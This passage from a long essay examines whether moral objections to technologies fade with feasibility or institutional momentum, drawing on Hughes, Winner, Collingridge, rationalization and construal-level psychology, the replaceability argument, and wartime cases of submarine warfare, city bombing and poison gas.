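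Some of the commitment is psychological. The Society Pages describes it as investing "materially in factories and emotionally in careers". This part of the theory comes closest to explaining a change in moral opinion. An engineer who has spent ten years on a system will find it painful to conclude that nobody should have built it, and will be tempted to avoid that conclusion.

Momentum can also keep people from building things. Hughes found that the inventor Elmer Sperry rarely met an established manufacturer willing to develop one of his devices if that meant abandoning a product line in which it had invested heavily. In *Momentum*, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg gives the later example of the electricity industry, which kept building around large central power stations even as small-scale generation was proving efficient. Hughes's theory therefore predicts that companies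 will pass up many feasible capabilities when these threaten what they already own.

Hughes thought momentum could be resisted. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with him, says he was convinced that technology is "quite tamable" and cites his finding that nervous local councils delayed electrification in Victorian England for years.

### The claim that possibility compels building

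Other writers have made the stronger claim that once something can be built, people will build it or feel obliged to. Three influential versions of this claim have different implications for moral objections.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that modern technology grows by itself. *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980) describes it as a system, no longer just one factor in society. His most thorough critic is the American political theorist Langdon Winner, whose *Autonomous Technology* (1977) sets out the conditions on which Ellul's argument depends. People everywhere must be willing to seek and use innovations, every technical field must have an organised body of practitioners, and there must be existing techniques to combine and modify. If all three conditions hold, somebody will sooner or later find whatever the existing techniques make possible. Ellul's supporting evidence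 was how often inventors reach the same result independently, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone in 1876.

Ellul's claim, however, was about technology as a whole. Winner quotes him as accepting that any single technique may meet barriers to its progress, so a company or country could give up one capability without refuting him. People who cite Ellul to show that a given weapon or AI system is inevitable are using an argument he did not make.

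In 1967 Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner at the System Development Corporation in California, wrote a paper called *The triumph of technology*, with the subtitle "'can' implies 'ought'". The subtitle reverses a principle associated with Kant, that people can have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Ozbekhan complained that planners had come to feel obliged to do things simply because they were feasible. Of the three versions, his is nearest to the erosion claim, because anyone who thinks this way will feel less entitled to object to something once it becomes possible. He was criticising the habit, though, and hoped that better planning would cure it.

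Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, is usually credited with the bluntest version of this idea, that what can be made will be made. The forecast is hard to test because a believer can always answer that somebody will eventually make whatever hasn't been made yet. It also doesn't account for moral objections, since it would come true whether objectors changed their minds or failed to stop the technology.

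People who dispute the idea that what can be built will be built usually list technologies that failed. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) gives the examples of the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. Neither example shows people declining a capability they could have had, because Betamax lost to another machine that did the same job, and archaeologists now think the Romans used water mills fairly widely.

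### What Winner and MacKenzie put in its place

Winner describes how Werner Heisenberg and other captured German physicists reacted to the news of Hiroshima in 1945. In Heisenberg's later reconstruction, he told his colleagues that individual scientists are replaceable, since Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have discovered nuclear fission a few years later if Otto Hahn had not. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that he and his colleagues could not suppress their new science, and that trying would only hand it to the "most irresponsible and most venal" engineers.

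Winner adds that the history of science offers little evidence that anyone has suppressed work because they feared its consequences. But quiet refusals seldom leave a record. Wiener's conduct was also less fatalistic than his book. In a letter published in January 1947, he refused to give a copy of his wartime work to an engineer developing guided missiles.

For Winner, the "technological imperative" begins once people have chosen a technology and have to supply everything it needs to work. A country that takes up the car needs factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. Each step is reasonable given the one before, and a society can end up making enormous investments it never chose. Winner compares this to having a child, a decision that commits the parents to many later ones.

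He also thinks the imperative becomes a moral standard. When people depend on electricity, building enough power stations comes to seem plainly right, and anyone who objects looks malicious or mad. Momentum can therefore make an objection less persuasive, as well as causing it to be overridden. The objector's premises may be as sound as ever, but everyone around them, and perhaps the objector too, now assumes the technology is necessary.

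The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied what keeps a technology moving in a particular direction, using nuclear missile guidance as his case. Missiles became steadily more accurate over several decades, as if accuracy were the natural direction of progress. In Hughes's summary of the research, Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued maximum accuracy because it was good at solving that problem, while other laboratories and manufacturers prioritized reliability and cost. Military strategists then adapted their plans to the more accurate missiles, which created demand for more accuracy.

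MacKenzie concluded that a technological trajectory can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and officials expect a trend to continue, so they fund it, train for it and plan around it, and these actions make it continue. If enough of them stopped expecting it, the trend might stop. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* applies the same reasoning to the public, warning that people who think a trend is inescapable will not bother to resist it.

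Critics now make this argument about AI. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) points out that the companies most insistent on AI's inevitability profit from its adoption. Some of his evidence that AI had achieved little economically is out of date, but his point about the companies' interests doesn't depend on it. His example of a reversal is American school districts banning smartphones after years in which everyone treated them as a fact of life. Those bans changed where children may use phones but didn't stop companies from making them. He concedes that the inevitability argument has force in national security, where rivals are developing the same weapons.

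In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary objects to the habit of discussing AI as an outside force to which people can only adapt. He finds this habit even among AI's critics, such as Senator Bernie Sanders. His most telling comparison is with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible and hinted at German interest. The letter helped start the American project, and the Americans built the bomb because they believed they were in a race with Germany, which never mounted a sustained effort.

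A self-fulfilling prophecy is difficult for any one participant to escape. A laboratory that privately stops believing in a race still competes with laboratories that believe in it. MacKenzie argues that a trend depends on shared expectations, but one doubter usually cannot change those expectations.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This later resistance to change is Hughes's momentum. As an example of the early ignorance, Winner notes that social scientists did not seriously ask what television does to children until children had been watching it for almost thirty years.

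The dilemma means that objectors can offer only a forecast early on, when heeding them would be easy, and colleagues can reasonably ask for evidence. Years later they may have that evidence, but by then the company has customers, staff and debts that make it harder to change course. Even an open-minded manager could therefore turn them down both times.

Collingridge's advice was to prefer technologies that people can correct easily if they turn out badly, and to keep alternatives alive. This does not help with some moral objections, because they do not rest on uncertain effects. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 knew quite well what it would do to a city, and someone who thinks it wrong to identify strangers in the street does not need thirty years of data. Such objections are strongest early, before momentum builds, and waiting for evidence only weakens them.

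### Telling elegance from momentum

If objections weaken because a solution is elegant, they should weaken when people understand it, even if nobody has spent anything on it. If momentum is the cause, they should weaken gradually as investment grows, and this can happen without a breakthrough. The two explanations also make different predictions about who will drop their objections and what would happen if the money disappeared.

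| Observation | If elegance is the cause | If momentum is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A brilliant design that nobody funds | Objections weaken anyway | Objections hold |
| A large, well-funded project that is stuck | Objections hold | Objections weaken |
| Who gives way first | Those who understand the design | Those whose jobs and budgets depend on the project |
| The sponsor withdraws | Objections stay weak, because the idea is still there | Objections may recover as people move to other work |

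The first two rows are the most useful because each has one cause, elegance or momentum, without the other. The hydrogen bomb programme in 1950 comes close to a funded project that was stuck, and Fermi joined it then. But he joined after a presidential order, which could have brought him back even if the programme had been tiny. The breakthrough of 1951 came when the programme already had money and staff, so we can't separate the effect of elegance from that of momentum in what followed.

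Comparing people inside one organisation avoids some of this difficulty, because they share the same rivals and superiors. Suppose a laboratory finds a workable route to a capability that many of its staff oppose. Researchers in another department can understand the result but have no stake in the project, while the reverse is true of the sales team. If the researchers' objections soften first, elegance is the likelier cause, whereas momentum is probably the cause if the sales team's do. The comparison should use the change in each group's objections, since the sales team may have objected less to begin with.

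This test is hard to run at AI companies because their capabilities improve gradually, with no moment of insight that can be dated, and spending has risen over the same years. Their equipment is also unusually flexible. A data centre can train a model for almost any purpose, much as BASF used its high-pressure expertise to make ammonia, then methanol, then petrol. A company can therefore give up one capability without wasting its investment, provided it can sell something else, so momentum should be a weak reason to break a promise to give one up. The pressure will be greater where the investment depends on that capability, which could become true of automated AI research if companies build their plans around it.

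## How feasibility could change a moral judgement

If feasibility weakens moral objections that never depended on it, there must be a mechanism. Momentum is one candidate, but it acts mostly on organisations. Psychologists have studied several ways a person's judgement might shift as something becomes more likely, closer or part of their daily work. Almost all of their research participants were students and members of the public, not expert teams that already had a capability.

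### Warming to what seems certain

People may come to accept things they expect to happen. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested this in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. They gave 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University a questionnaire that opened with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1%. There were five versions of the forecast, ranging from Al Gore winning by 51% to 43% to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

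Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate as more desirable when the forecast gave him a better chance of winning, even if he belonged to the other party, although Democrats' ratings of Bush rose only slightly. The forecast did not affect the ratings of people without a party. In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that tuition fees were 20%, 50% or 80% likely to rise or fall, by a large or a small amount. Students minded a large rise less when it was more likely, and wanted a large cut less when it was less likely. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes. Some of the printed test statistics do not match the significance levels beside them, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

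The people whose ratings changed were those who cared about the outcome, and moral objectors also care. But the ratings changed only partly. Students always preferred a fee cut to a fee increase, and Republicans still rated Bush far more highly than Democrats did. Kay and colleagues also asked only whether an outcome was desirable, and a student who minds a fee increase less because it is coming may still think it unfair.

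Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, studied what happens when an expected change arrives. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) contains three field studies:

- **A ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco.** Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before it took effect and 50 in the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group liked the ban more.
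- **A ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario.** Smokers reported where they smoked, and later answered the same question again. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* explains that those who answered again after the ban began now recalled smoking less in the forbidden places. Those who answered again just before it began did not change their estimates. The two groups had 127 and 121 members.
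- **Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017.** Laurin surveyed 621 Americans twice before it and once in the three days after. Participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. The shift appeared even among people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

The San Francisco study is very small and compares different people, and the Ontario study measured memories of smoking, not approval of the ban. The inauguration study is stronger, though Americans may give any new president some goodwill. In all three cases, people knew the change was possible and coming well before it took effect, and their answers shifted when it did. If the same holds in an AI lab, objections should soften when the company launches a capability, which may be long after a demonstration shows it can be built.

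A demonstration might even harden objections. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 undergraduates that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would lower them if officials voted for the change, which was likely. Compared with students who had read only about the experts, those who thought the change was certain liked it more and those who thought it was only probable liked it less. Among frequent drivers, the standardised effects were 0.41 and −0.40. In a second experiment, 258 American adults reacted the same way to a ban on using phones while driving, and even a small chance that the ban would fail produced resistance. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India.

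These results do not fit neatly with the election study, in which a forecast well short of certainty made people warmer. Perhaps people resist a speed limit because it takes away something they can do, and they keep resisting while that might still work. A prototype usually leaves open whether the company will build the product, so by this reasoning objectors should object more strongly when they see it and relent once the decision looks final. The physicists of 1950 and 1951 fit that pattern fairly well, since many of them fell silent when further opposition had become futile.

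Much of this research draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done or cannot avoid. In one classic test of the theory, researchers get people to argue against their own opinion and then measure whether the opinion has changed. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses a replication that found no effect, and concludes that there are substantial concerns about the method's reliability. Kay and Laurin used other methods, but their work relies on the same theory.

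### Near and distant decisions

People may mainly ask whether something would be good when it is far off, and how to get it done when it is close. Construal level theory predicts this. According to the theory, people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail.

In 1998 Liberman and Trope tested the prediction by asking students at Tel Aviv University to choose two course assignments, one to start at once and another to start nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. The readings were either in Hebrew, which made the assignment easy, or in English, which made it hard. The topic was either interesting, such as romantic love, or dull, such as the history of social psychology. Students put ease ahead of interest when choosing the immediate assignment, but did the reverse for the later one.

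*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) describes a similar pattern in gambling. People bid most for a likely but small prize when the gamble was that day, and most for an unlikely but large prize when it was two months away. The review gives no effect sizes for either result.

A team with a workable design is like a student whose assignment starts today. Its members have parts to order and faults to fix, and they give less weight to whether anyone should have what they are building. On this account, they have stopped thinking about that question without changing their minds about it, and their objection should return if somebody raises the question.

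The theory also applies more directly to moral judgement. Trope and Liberman suggest that an act may seem worse from a distance, when people think of it as "cheating", than up close, when they think of it as peeking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged distant wrongs more harshly than near ones, but Gong and Medin later found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, ran four larger studies to resolve the conflict. Two of them varied distance in time, which had no systematic effect.

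Recent replications have cast doubt on the theory's basic assumption. For *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), 78 laboratories repeated an experiment from the 1998 paper that tested whether people describe an action more abstractly when they imagine doing it next year rather than tomorrow. Describing locking a door as "securing the house", for example, is more abstract than describing it as "putting a key in the lock". The original experiment, with 32 participants, found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. The replication, with 2,941, found 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the original who imagined next year was more abstract than about 82% of those who imagined tomorrow. In the replication the figure was about 53%, where 50% would mean no difference.

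Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blaming inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. They also reported a reanalysis and a new study that did find an effect. But another team repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with larger samples, 6,513 people in all, and 19 failed to replicate, according to *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025).

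Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment on wording but not the one on course assignments. FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the 1998 paper. The finding that feasibility weighs more in near decisions has therefore probably never been tested on this scale. Given how the rest of the theory has fared, this finding is weak support for the erosion claim.

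### Keeping the principle and excusing the conduct

The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually refrain from doing wrong because they would condemn themselves for it. He thought they could switch off this self-condemnation for a particular act while still holding the moral standard that the act breaks. He called this moral disengagement and listed eight ways of doing it. Of these, euphemism, diffused responsibility and favourable comparison suit technical work especially well.

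Suppose Carla, who objected to a tool that identifies strangers from photographs, now works on it. Her team calls it "contact recall", which makes it sound like a memory aid. She designs the menus, while others train the model or decide who may buy it, so no one person seems responsible for identifying strangers. A rival's tool also displays home addresses, so theirs looks restrained by comparison. If a journalist asked Carla about the rival's tool, she might still answer that people are entitled to walk down a street unrecognised. That answer would suggest that she still holds her original principle but applies it only to other companies.

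Disengagement could also explain why objections weaken when a workable path to the capability appears. Until then, Carla has done nothing she needs to excuse, and she can object without giving anything up. Once the path appears, she is given tasks that she has to reconcile with her earlier objection. If this is what happens, taking part in the work weakens her objection, and feasibility matters only because it creates that work.

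Experimental evidence supports parts of Bandura's account. In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson asked students to punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which were fake. Students chose stronger shocks when they believed a group's average choice would set the level than when each was solely responsible.

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) questioned prison staff in three southern American states for *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*. Members of execution teams offered more justifications for the death penalty, and disowned personal responsibility more, than guards who had no part in executions. Staff who comforted the families involved showed the least moral disengagement. But the researchers did not follow anyone over time, so the executioners may have thought this way before they joined the teams.

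Two interview studies come closer to AI laboratories. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought the questions in ethics guidelines were for someone else to answer, such as whoever worked on the software before or after them. Widder and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed contributors to a public project for making deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people). Their software already worked. Many of them believed that technology is neutral and its progress inevitable, and these beliefs shaped what they felt responsible for.

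In both studies, engineers reasoned much as Bandura would predict. Neither study recorded what the engineers thought before the software worked, so the interviews cannot show that anyone's objection weakened. No study seems to have followed an expert team from before a capability looked feasible until after it did.

### Arguments that recur

People tend to defend new technologies in public with the same few arguments. *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics* (2007), by Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, catalogues them (NEST stands for "new and emerging science and technology"). One is that the technology is inevitable, which makes an objection look pointless without showing that it is wrong.

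Another argument appeals to precedent. A defender of face identification might say that police officers already show photographs to witnesses, and that nobody minds when a shopkeeper recognises a customer. An objector can answer that identifying everyone instantly is different, or that the older practices were wrong too. The argument from precedent probably becomes more persuasive once a working product exists, because people can compare its features with familiar ones instead of having to imagine them.

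Swierstra and Rip also describe an argument from habituation. People objected to earlier technologies and got used to them, so they will get used to this one. This argument uses the erosion claim, the prediction that objections will fade, as a reason to discount them now. But people get used to bad things as well as good ones. Their later acceptance would count against the objection only if experience had shown their fears to be mistaken. The reason to drop the objection would then be that experience, which nobody has yet.

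### The replaceability argument

The argument that someone else will build the thing anyway deserves more attention, because it is sometimes correct. Heisenberg used a version of it after Hiroshima, and AI companies use it when they explain why they will not stop alone. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. If we refuse, someone else will build the capability.
2. They will build it about as soon, and it will do about as much harm.
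3. So our refusal will not reduce the harm.
4. If refusing will not reduce the harm, we have no reason to refuse.

The word "will" in the opening step usually means "probably". Suppose Carla's company thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody launches a face-identification tool this year if the company takes part, and an 80% chance if it refuses. Refusing lowers the chance by ten percentage points, a difference the company would miss if it rounded both figures up to certainty. If a year with the tool on sale would lead to 1,000 cases of stalking, refusing prevents 100 of them on average.

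On these figures, refusing is worthwhile if 0.10 × H is greater than C, where H is the harm avoided if the tool does not arrive this year and C is the loss from refusing, measured in the same units. H is easy to overestimate. If the tool would arrive next year anyway, H is one year of harm, not all the harm the tool will ever do. C depends on what the company gives up. Preventing 100 cases of stalking easily justifies giving up a minor product, but it is much harder to justify closing the company and putting 2,000 people out of work.

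The effect of a refusal also depends on how many others refuse. If five companies are working on the tool and each independently has a 40% chance of succeeding this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

| Companies that refuse | Chance that someone succeeds this year | Fall caused by the latest refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | |
| One | 87% | 5 points |
| Two | 78% | 9 points |
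| Three | 64% | 14 points |
| Four | 40% | 24 points |
| All five | 0% | 40 points |

The first company to refuse achieves the least, and can truthfully say so, although refusals by all five would keep the tool off the market for the year. If a company goes ahead only because its rivals would release the tool anyway, it should want an agreement that binds all five. A company that cites its rivals but shows no interest in such an agreement probably has another reason for going ahead.

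Real companies' chances of success are not independent. If the refusing company's engineers and customers move to the other four, those four become more likely to succeed and the refusal achieves less. The refusal achieves more if building the tool would have shown the others that the tool was possible, as York thought the American hydrogen bomb test did for the Soviets.

Refusing can also make things worse. Suppose whoever launches first takes the whole market, and Carla's company would be first if it took part. Its tool would have safeguards but still lead to 1,000 cases of stalking. The company that replaced it would be careless, and its tool would lead to 1,500. If Carla's company takes part, the expected harm is 90% of 1,000, or 900 cases. If it refuses, the expected harm is 80% of 1,500, or 1,200. Refusing is the worse choice if the replacement's tool would cause over 12.5% more harm,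 because 80% of 1,125 is also 900.

This calculation assumes that the careful tool keeps the careless one off the market. If customers can buy both, Carla's company adds its own harm to its rival's. The calculation also relies on the company's own opinion of who is careful, and every company in the race can consider itself careful.

The last step of the replaceability argument assumes that only outcomes count. The philosopher Bernard Williams challenged this assumption in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with the story of George, a chemist who badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. If only outcomes matter, he should take the job.

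Williams thought that this reasoning ignored George's integrity. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that a moral theory is too demanding if it requires them to abandon their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. A critic can reply that George puts his own innocence ahead of the people whom the keener chemist's weapons may kill. Estimates of probability can't settle whether it matters who does the harm, so someone who agrees with Williams could accept every figure above and still refuse. The argument applies more naturally to a person than to a company, whose staff and owners have different commitments, although a company can still break its promises.

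Even where the replaceability argument succeeds, it shows only that refusing would not help, not that the tool is harmless. Someone who accepts the argument should still regret that the tool exists and support efforts to restrict it. An engineer who moves from "this is wrong but I can't prevent it" to "there is nothing wrong with this" has drawn a conclusion that the argument doesn't support.

### When a path is a good reason to reconsider

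Learning how a capability works may answer a moral objection, though the mere fact that it is feasible does not. Before anyone knows how to build something, objectors have to guess how it would work, and they may object to a feature that the real version lacks. Suppose someone opposes voice assistants because a company would hold recordings of people's homes. Engineers then find a way to process speech entirely on the device, so that no recording leaves the room. That person could then legitimately drop the objection. The same discovery would not answer a parent who dislikes children growing up giving orders to a machine.

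The earlier objection may also have been careless. People rarely examine an opinion when holding it has no consequences for them, as when they oppose a capability that nobody can build. Once the capability becomes feasible, they have a reason to think harder, and some may find that they were only reacting to something unfamiliar. So when an objection fades, the first judgement was not necessarily the sounder one.

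One way to check whether people are responding to what they have learned is to see whether they change their minds in both directions. Learning how a capability could be built can reveal new dangers as well as remove old ones, so some people who were relaxed should become worried, as Hinton did. Sometimes everyone moves towards building it because the method plainly answers the original objection. If it does not, and the people with the most to gain move furthest, self-interest is a better explanation than new evidence.

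## Other weapons: promises broken and promises kept

In 1951 the United States was at war and its physicists had a workable hydrogen bomb design, so it is hard to say how much each did to end their resistance. Older weapons make it easier to separate the two causes. After the First World War, governments promised restraint in using submarines, bombers and poison gas. Armies and navies had already used all three in the war, so everyone knew what they could do. If a government later broke its promise, it cannot have done so because it discovered that the weapon was feasible.

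A government's motives are harder to judge than a scientist's. It may sign a ban because its people find the weapon repugnant, or because it never much wanted it. How officials acted once the promise became hard to keep is better evidence.

### Submarines against merchant ships

A submarine is safest when it attacks unseen. The main naval powers agreed rules in London in 1930, and confirmed them in 1936, that took away this advantage against merchant ships. Unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search, the submarine's captain had to get the ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it, and lifeboats on the open sea did not normally count as safety. The objection behind the rules was largely moral, since merchant sailors were civilians, but the rules also clearly served Britain's interests because it depended on seaborne trade.

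The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia among the countries that joined in 1937, but they gave up nothing by signing because none of them had a coast. Germany's promise mattered more, and it was unusually firm. In June 1935 the minister responsible for the Royal Navy told Parliament that Germany would accept the rules "irrespective of whether they are adhered to by all other Powers" (Hansard, 1935).

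A German submarine broke the promise on the first day of war with Britain, 3 September 1939, when it torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people. Hitler had ordered his captains to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States, and unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the Americans into the previous war. By October German submarines were attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. Because Hitler's reasons for restraint were practical, the broken promise is little evidence about whether moral objections last.

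In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) argues that the *Athenia*'s attacker made a mistake his training had prepared him to make. The German submarine corps had built its doctrine around attacks on trade, despite the agreements its government had signed. The Royal Navy saw little value in such attacks, and its captains were slower to make them. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to stop it for a search, although it could easily have torpedoed the liner. A German aircraft then chased the submarine away. *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law.

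American conduct is a better test of a moral objection, because the United States had gone to war in 1917 partly over German attacks on merchant ships. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) points out that the submarine campaign violated both international law and the Navy's own instructions. The Navy reissued those instructions in 1944, after more than two years of sinking ships without warning, and they still required captains to follow the London rules.

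Stark had planned the order in advance. *Execute Against Japan*, Wisecup's (2010) review of Holwitt's book, describes a proposal for unrestricted warfare that came from the Naval War College in March 1941. The General Board, a panel of senior officers, rejected it, but Stark kept the report. He knew the State Department would never consent, so he did not raise the matter before the country was at war. Instead he let the admiral commanding the fleet in Asia know what to expect. No document seems to show that civilian leaders took part in the decision. If they did not, nobody overrode the diplomats' objection, because Stark had avoided hearing it.

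Many submariners had understood the treaty to mean that a captain who torpedoed a merchant ship without warning could be "hunted down and captured or sunk as pirates". Richard Voge, who commanded a submarine when the order came, wrote that his colleagues had prepared for "an orthodox, an ethical war". Other officers later recalled having no qualms. One of them, in an interview that Holwitt quotes, asked who could have any after "the carnage at Pearl Harbor", and added that every Japanese ship was serving the war effort in some way. The argument about shipping had already been available while the United States was condemning such attacks, so anger at Pearl Harbor probably came first, and the argument helped to justify what followed.

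No technical success prompted the change. The Navy had just given its submarines a secret new torpedo warhead, which worked so badly that crews could not rely on their torpedoes until October 1943. In any case, German submarines had sunk merchant ships in large numbers in 1917, so the method was not new. Legro's explanation doesn't fit the Americans well either, since their navy had also trained them to fight warships. Training may determine whether a captain crosses a line by accident, which is Legro's main subject, but a surprise attack and an order were enough to make the Americans cross it deliberately.

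Some scruples survived. Slade Cutter, one of the most successful American captains, sank three small Japanese fishing boats in three days, found no survivors and refused to sink any more. When he asked his admiral for guidance, the admiral replied, "let your conscience be your guide". Another captain, Dudley Morton, had ordered his crew to fire on shipwrecked soldiers and their lifeboats in January 1943. Many of the men in the water turned out to be Indian prisoners of war. Holwitt blames the Navy's leaders for never defining the limits of unrestricted warfare. They had abandoned the written rule without replacing it, so each captain had to set his own limits.

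After the war the judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had broken the London rules. They did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that American submarines fought the same way from the country's first day in the war. The rules are still formally in force.

### The bombing of cities

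On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise never to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Roosevelt (1939) called such bombing "inhuman barbarism", but his proposal would bind each government only if its opponents kept to the same rules. Bullitt (1939), the American ambassador in Paris, telegraphed the French reply the same day. Hitler told the German parliament that he had ordered his air force to attack only military objectives, and threatened terrible retaliation if the enemy did otherwise. Within two weeks his headquarters had announced that German forces would bombard open towns in Poland, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939).

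Roosevelt kept objecting to the bombing of civilians. In *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939), he wrote that he was "deeply shocked". That December, in *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939), he asked American manufacturers to remember the country's condemnation before they sold aircraft to nations that bombed civilians. The United States was still neutral, so it lost little by objecting except some sales.

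The limit between Britain and Germany lasted about nine months. British bombers attacked the German town of Mönchengladbach in May 1940, though the first raid may have been unauthorized, and Germany did not respond in kind. On the night of 24 August, a dozen German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Legro cites evidence that Churchill knew the London raid was an accident and wanted a pretext. Churchill had asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by the beginning of September.

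Legro attributes the different reactions to what each air force saw as its purpose. The Royal Air Force had spent 20 years promoting the idea that bombers could win a war by breaking the enemy's morale, and had founded colleges that taught it. The German air force mainly expected to support the army. This resembles Hughes's technological momentum. Britain had the aircraft, staff and theory for bombing, so that was the plan its officers could offer.

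The military situation probably mattered at least as much. France had fallen, and Churchill wrote in July 1940 that he saw no way to defeat Hitler without a devastating air attack on Germany. He had opposed unrestricted bombing as recently as 7 May, but his objection was the practical one that Germany seemed stronger in the air, and he could drop it without changing his moral views.

Feasibility did play a part, though not the one the erosion claim predicts. The failure of the acceptable method pushed Britain towards the one it had condemned. Bombers could hit a city, but they mostly could not hit only the factories inside it. In *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, Wrage recalls a joke among American crews that they could hit any city so long as it was big enough. In 1941 a British inquiry, the Butt report, found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their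 target had come within five miles of it. Rather than stop, the government told its bomber force in February 1942 to concentrate on the morale of the civilian population.

The American bombing of Japan is a less clear case. In March 1945 American aircraft burned a large part of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night. A raid on that scale was possible only because a new long-range bomber and captured island bases had brought Japan within reach a few months earlier, so the new capability and the change in conduct came close together. But by then the United States had been at war for more than three years and its crews had been bombing German cities through cloud since 1943, so the war had already weakened American restraint before Tokyo came within reach.

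The old objection returned after the war. The advisers who condemned the hydrogen bomb in 1949 because it would slaughter civilians were repeating, on a larger scale, an objection that Roosevelt had made ten years before and that nobody had since refuted.

### Poison gas

Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use. In 1939 Britain and Germany renewed their promise not to use gas, while each prepared for the other to break it. Neither used gas against the other on the battlefield in almost six years of war, though several incidents could have served as an excuse.

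In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used gas and killed several German soldiers. German commanders chose to believe that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship with a secret cargo of gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, and the gas caused many of the deaths. The Allies censored the news, and when they could no longer hide the accident they repeated that they would not use gas first.

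Fear of retaliation is the most obvious explanation, and it fits the cases where countries did use gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could retaliate with gas. In 1942 British officers had little doubt that Japan was using gas, but the army preferred to ignore it because retaliating might bring gas attacks on India.

Legro thinks military habit mattered too. German generals wanted fast-moving campaigns, but gas slowed an advance and burdened supply lines. British army officers disliked a weapon that brought civilian chemists into their business, and the air force did not want gas to take space from explosives. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. They seem to have been looking for reasons not to start using it themselves.

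The people deciding showed little sign of moral conviction. While the German army held back from using gas in battle, the German state was murdering Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers in enormous numbers. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study using gas against Germany, and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against a gas attack on military grounds, and he grudgingly gave way.

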